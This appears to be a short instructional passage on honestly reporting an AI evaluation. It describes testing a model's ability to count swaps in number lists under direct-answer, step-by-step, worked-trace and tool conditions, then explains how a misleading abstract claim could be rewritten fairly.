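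> We tested Model C, version 2026-10-14, through its developer's service on 2 December 2026. The test set was 200 random lists of eight different numbers from 0 to 99, with one attempt per list and reasoning off throughout. When we allowed only a number as the answer, the model was right on 22 lists. Always answering 14 would have been right on 19. When we asked the model to write out its steps but gave no method, it was right on 128. With a worked trace of another list in the prompt, it was right on 186, and on 181 of those every line of its own trace was also correct. We wrote six versions of the worked trace and chose one using lists outside the test set. With a Python tool and no method in the prompt, the model was right on 198. No answer reached the 20,000-token limit, and a second run changed each score by at most 3 percentage points. The appendix contains all the prompts and our code.

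The original sentence would have badly misled readers about this model. Its direct answers were barely better than the guessing baseline, but it got 64% right using its own steps and 93% with the trace. The report also makes clear that people wrote the trace, so readers won't take the 93% as evidence that the model can find such a layout by itself.

The passage gives no results for Model C with reasoning on, which is how many people would use it. Because the evaluator reported the setting, a reader can see that this test is missing and run it. A fair sentence for the abstract would be: "With reasoning off, Model C rarely gave the right number of swaps in a direct answer, but it usually did when we supplied a worked trace."
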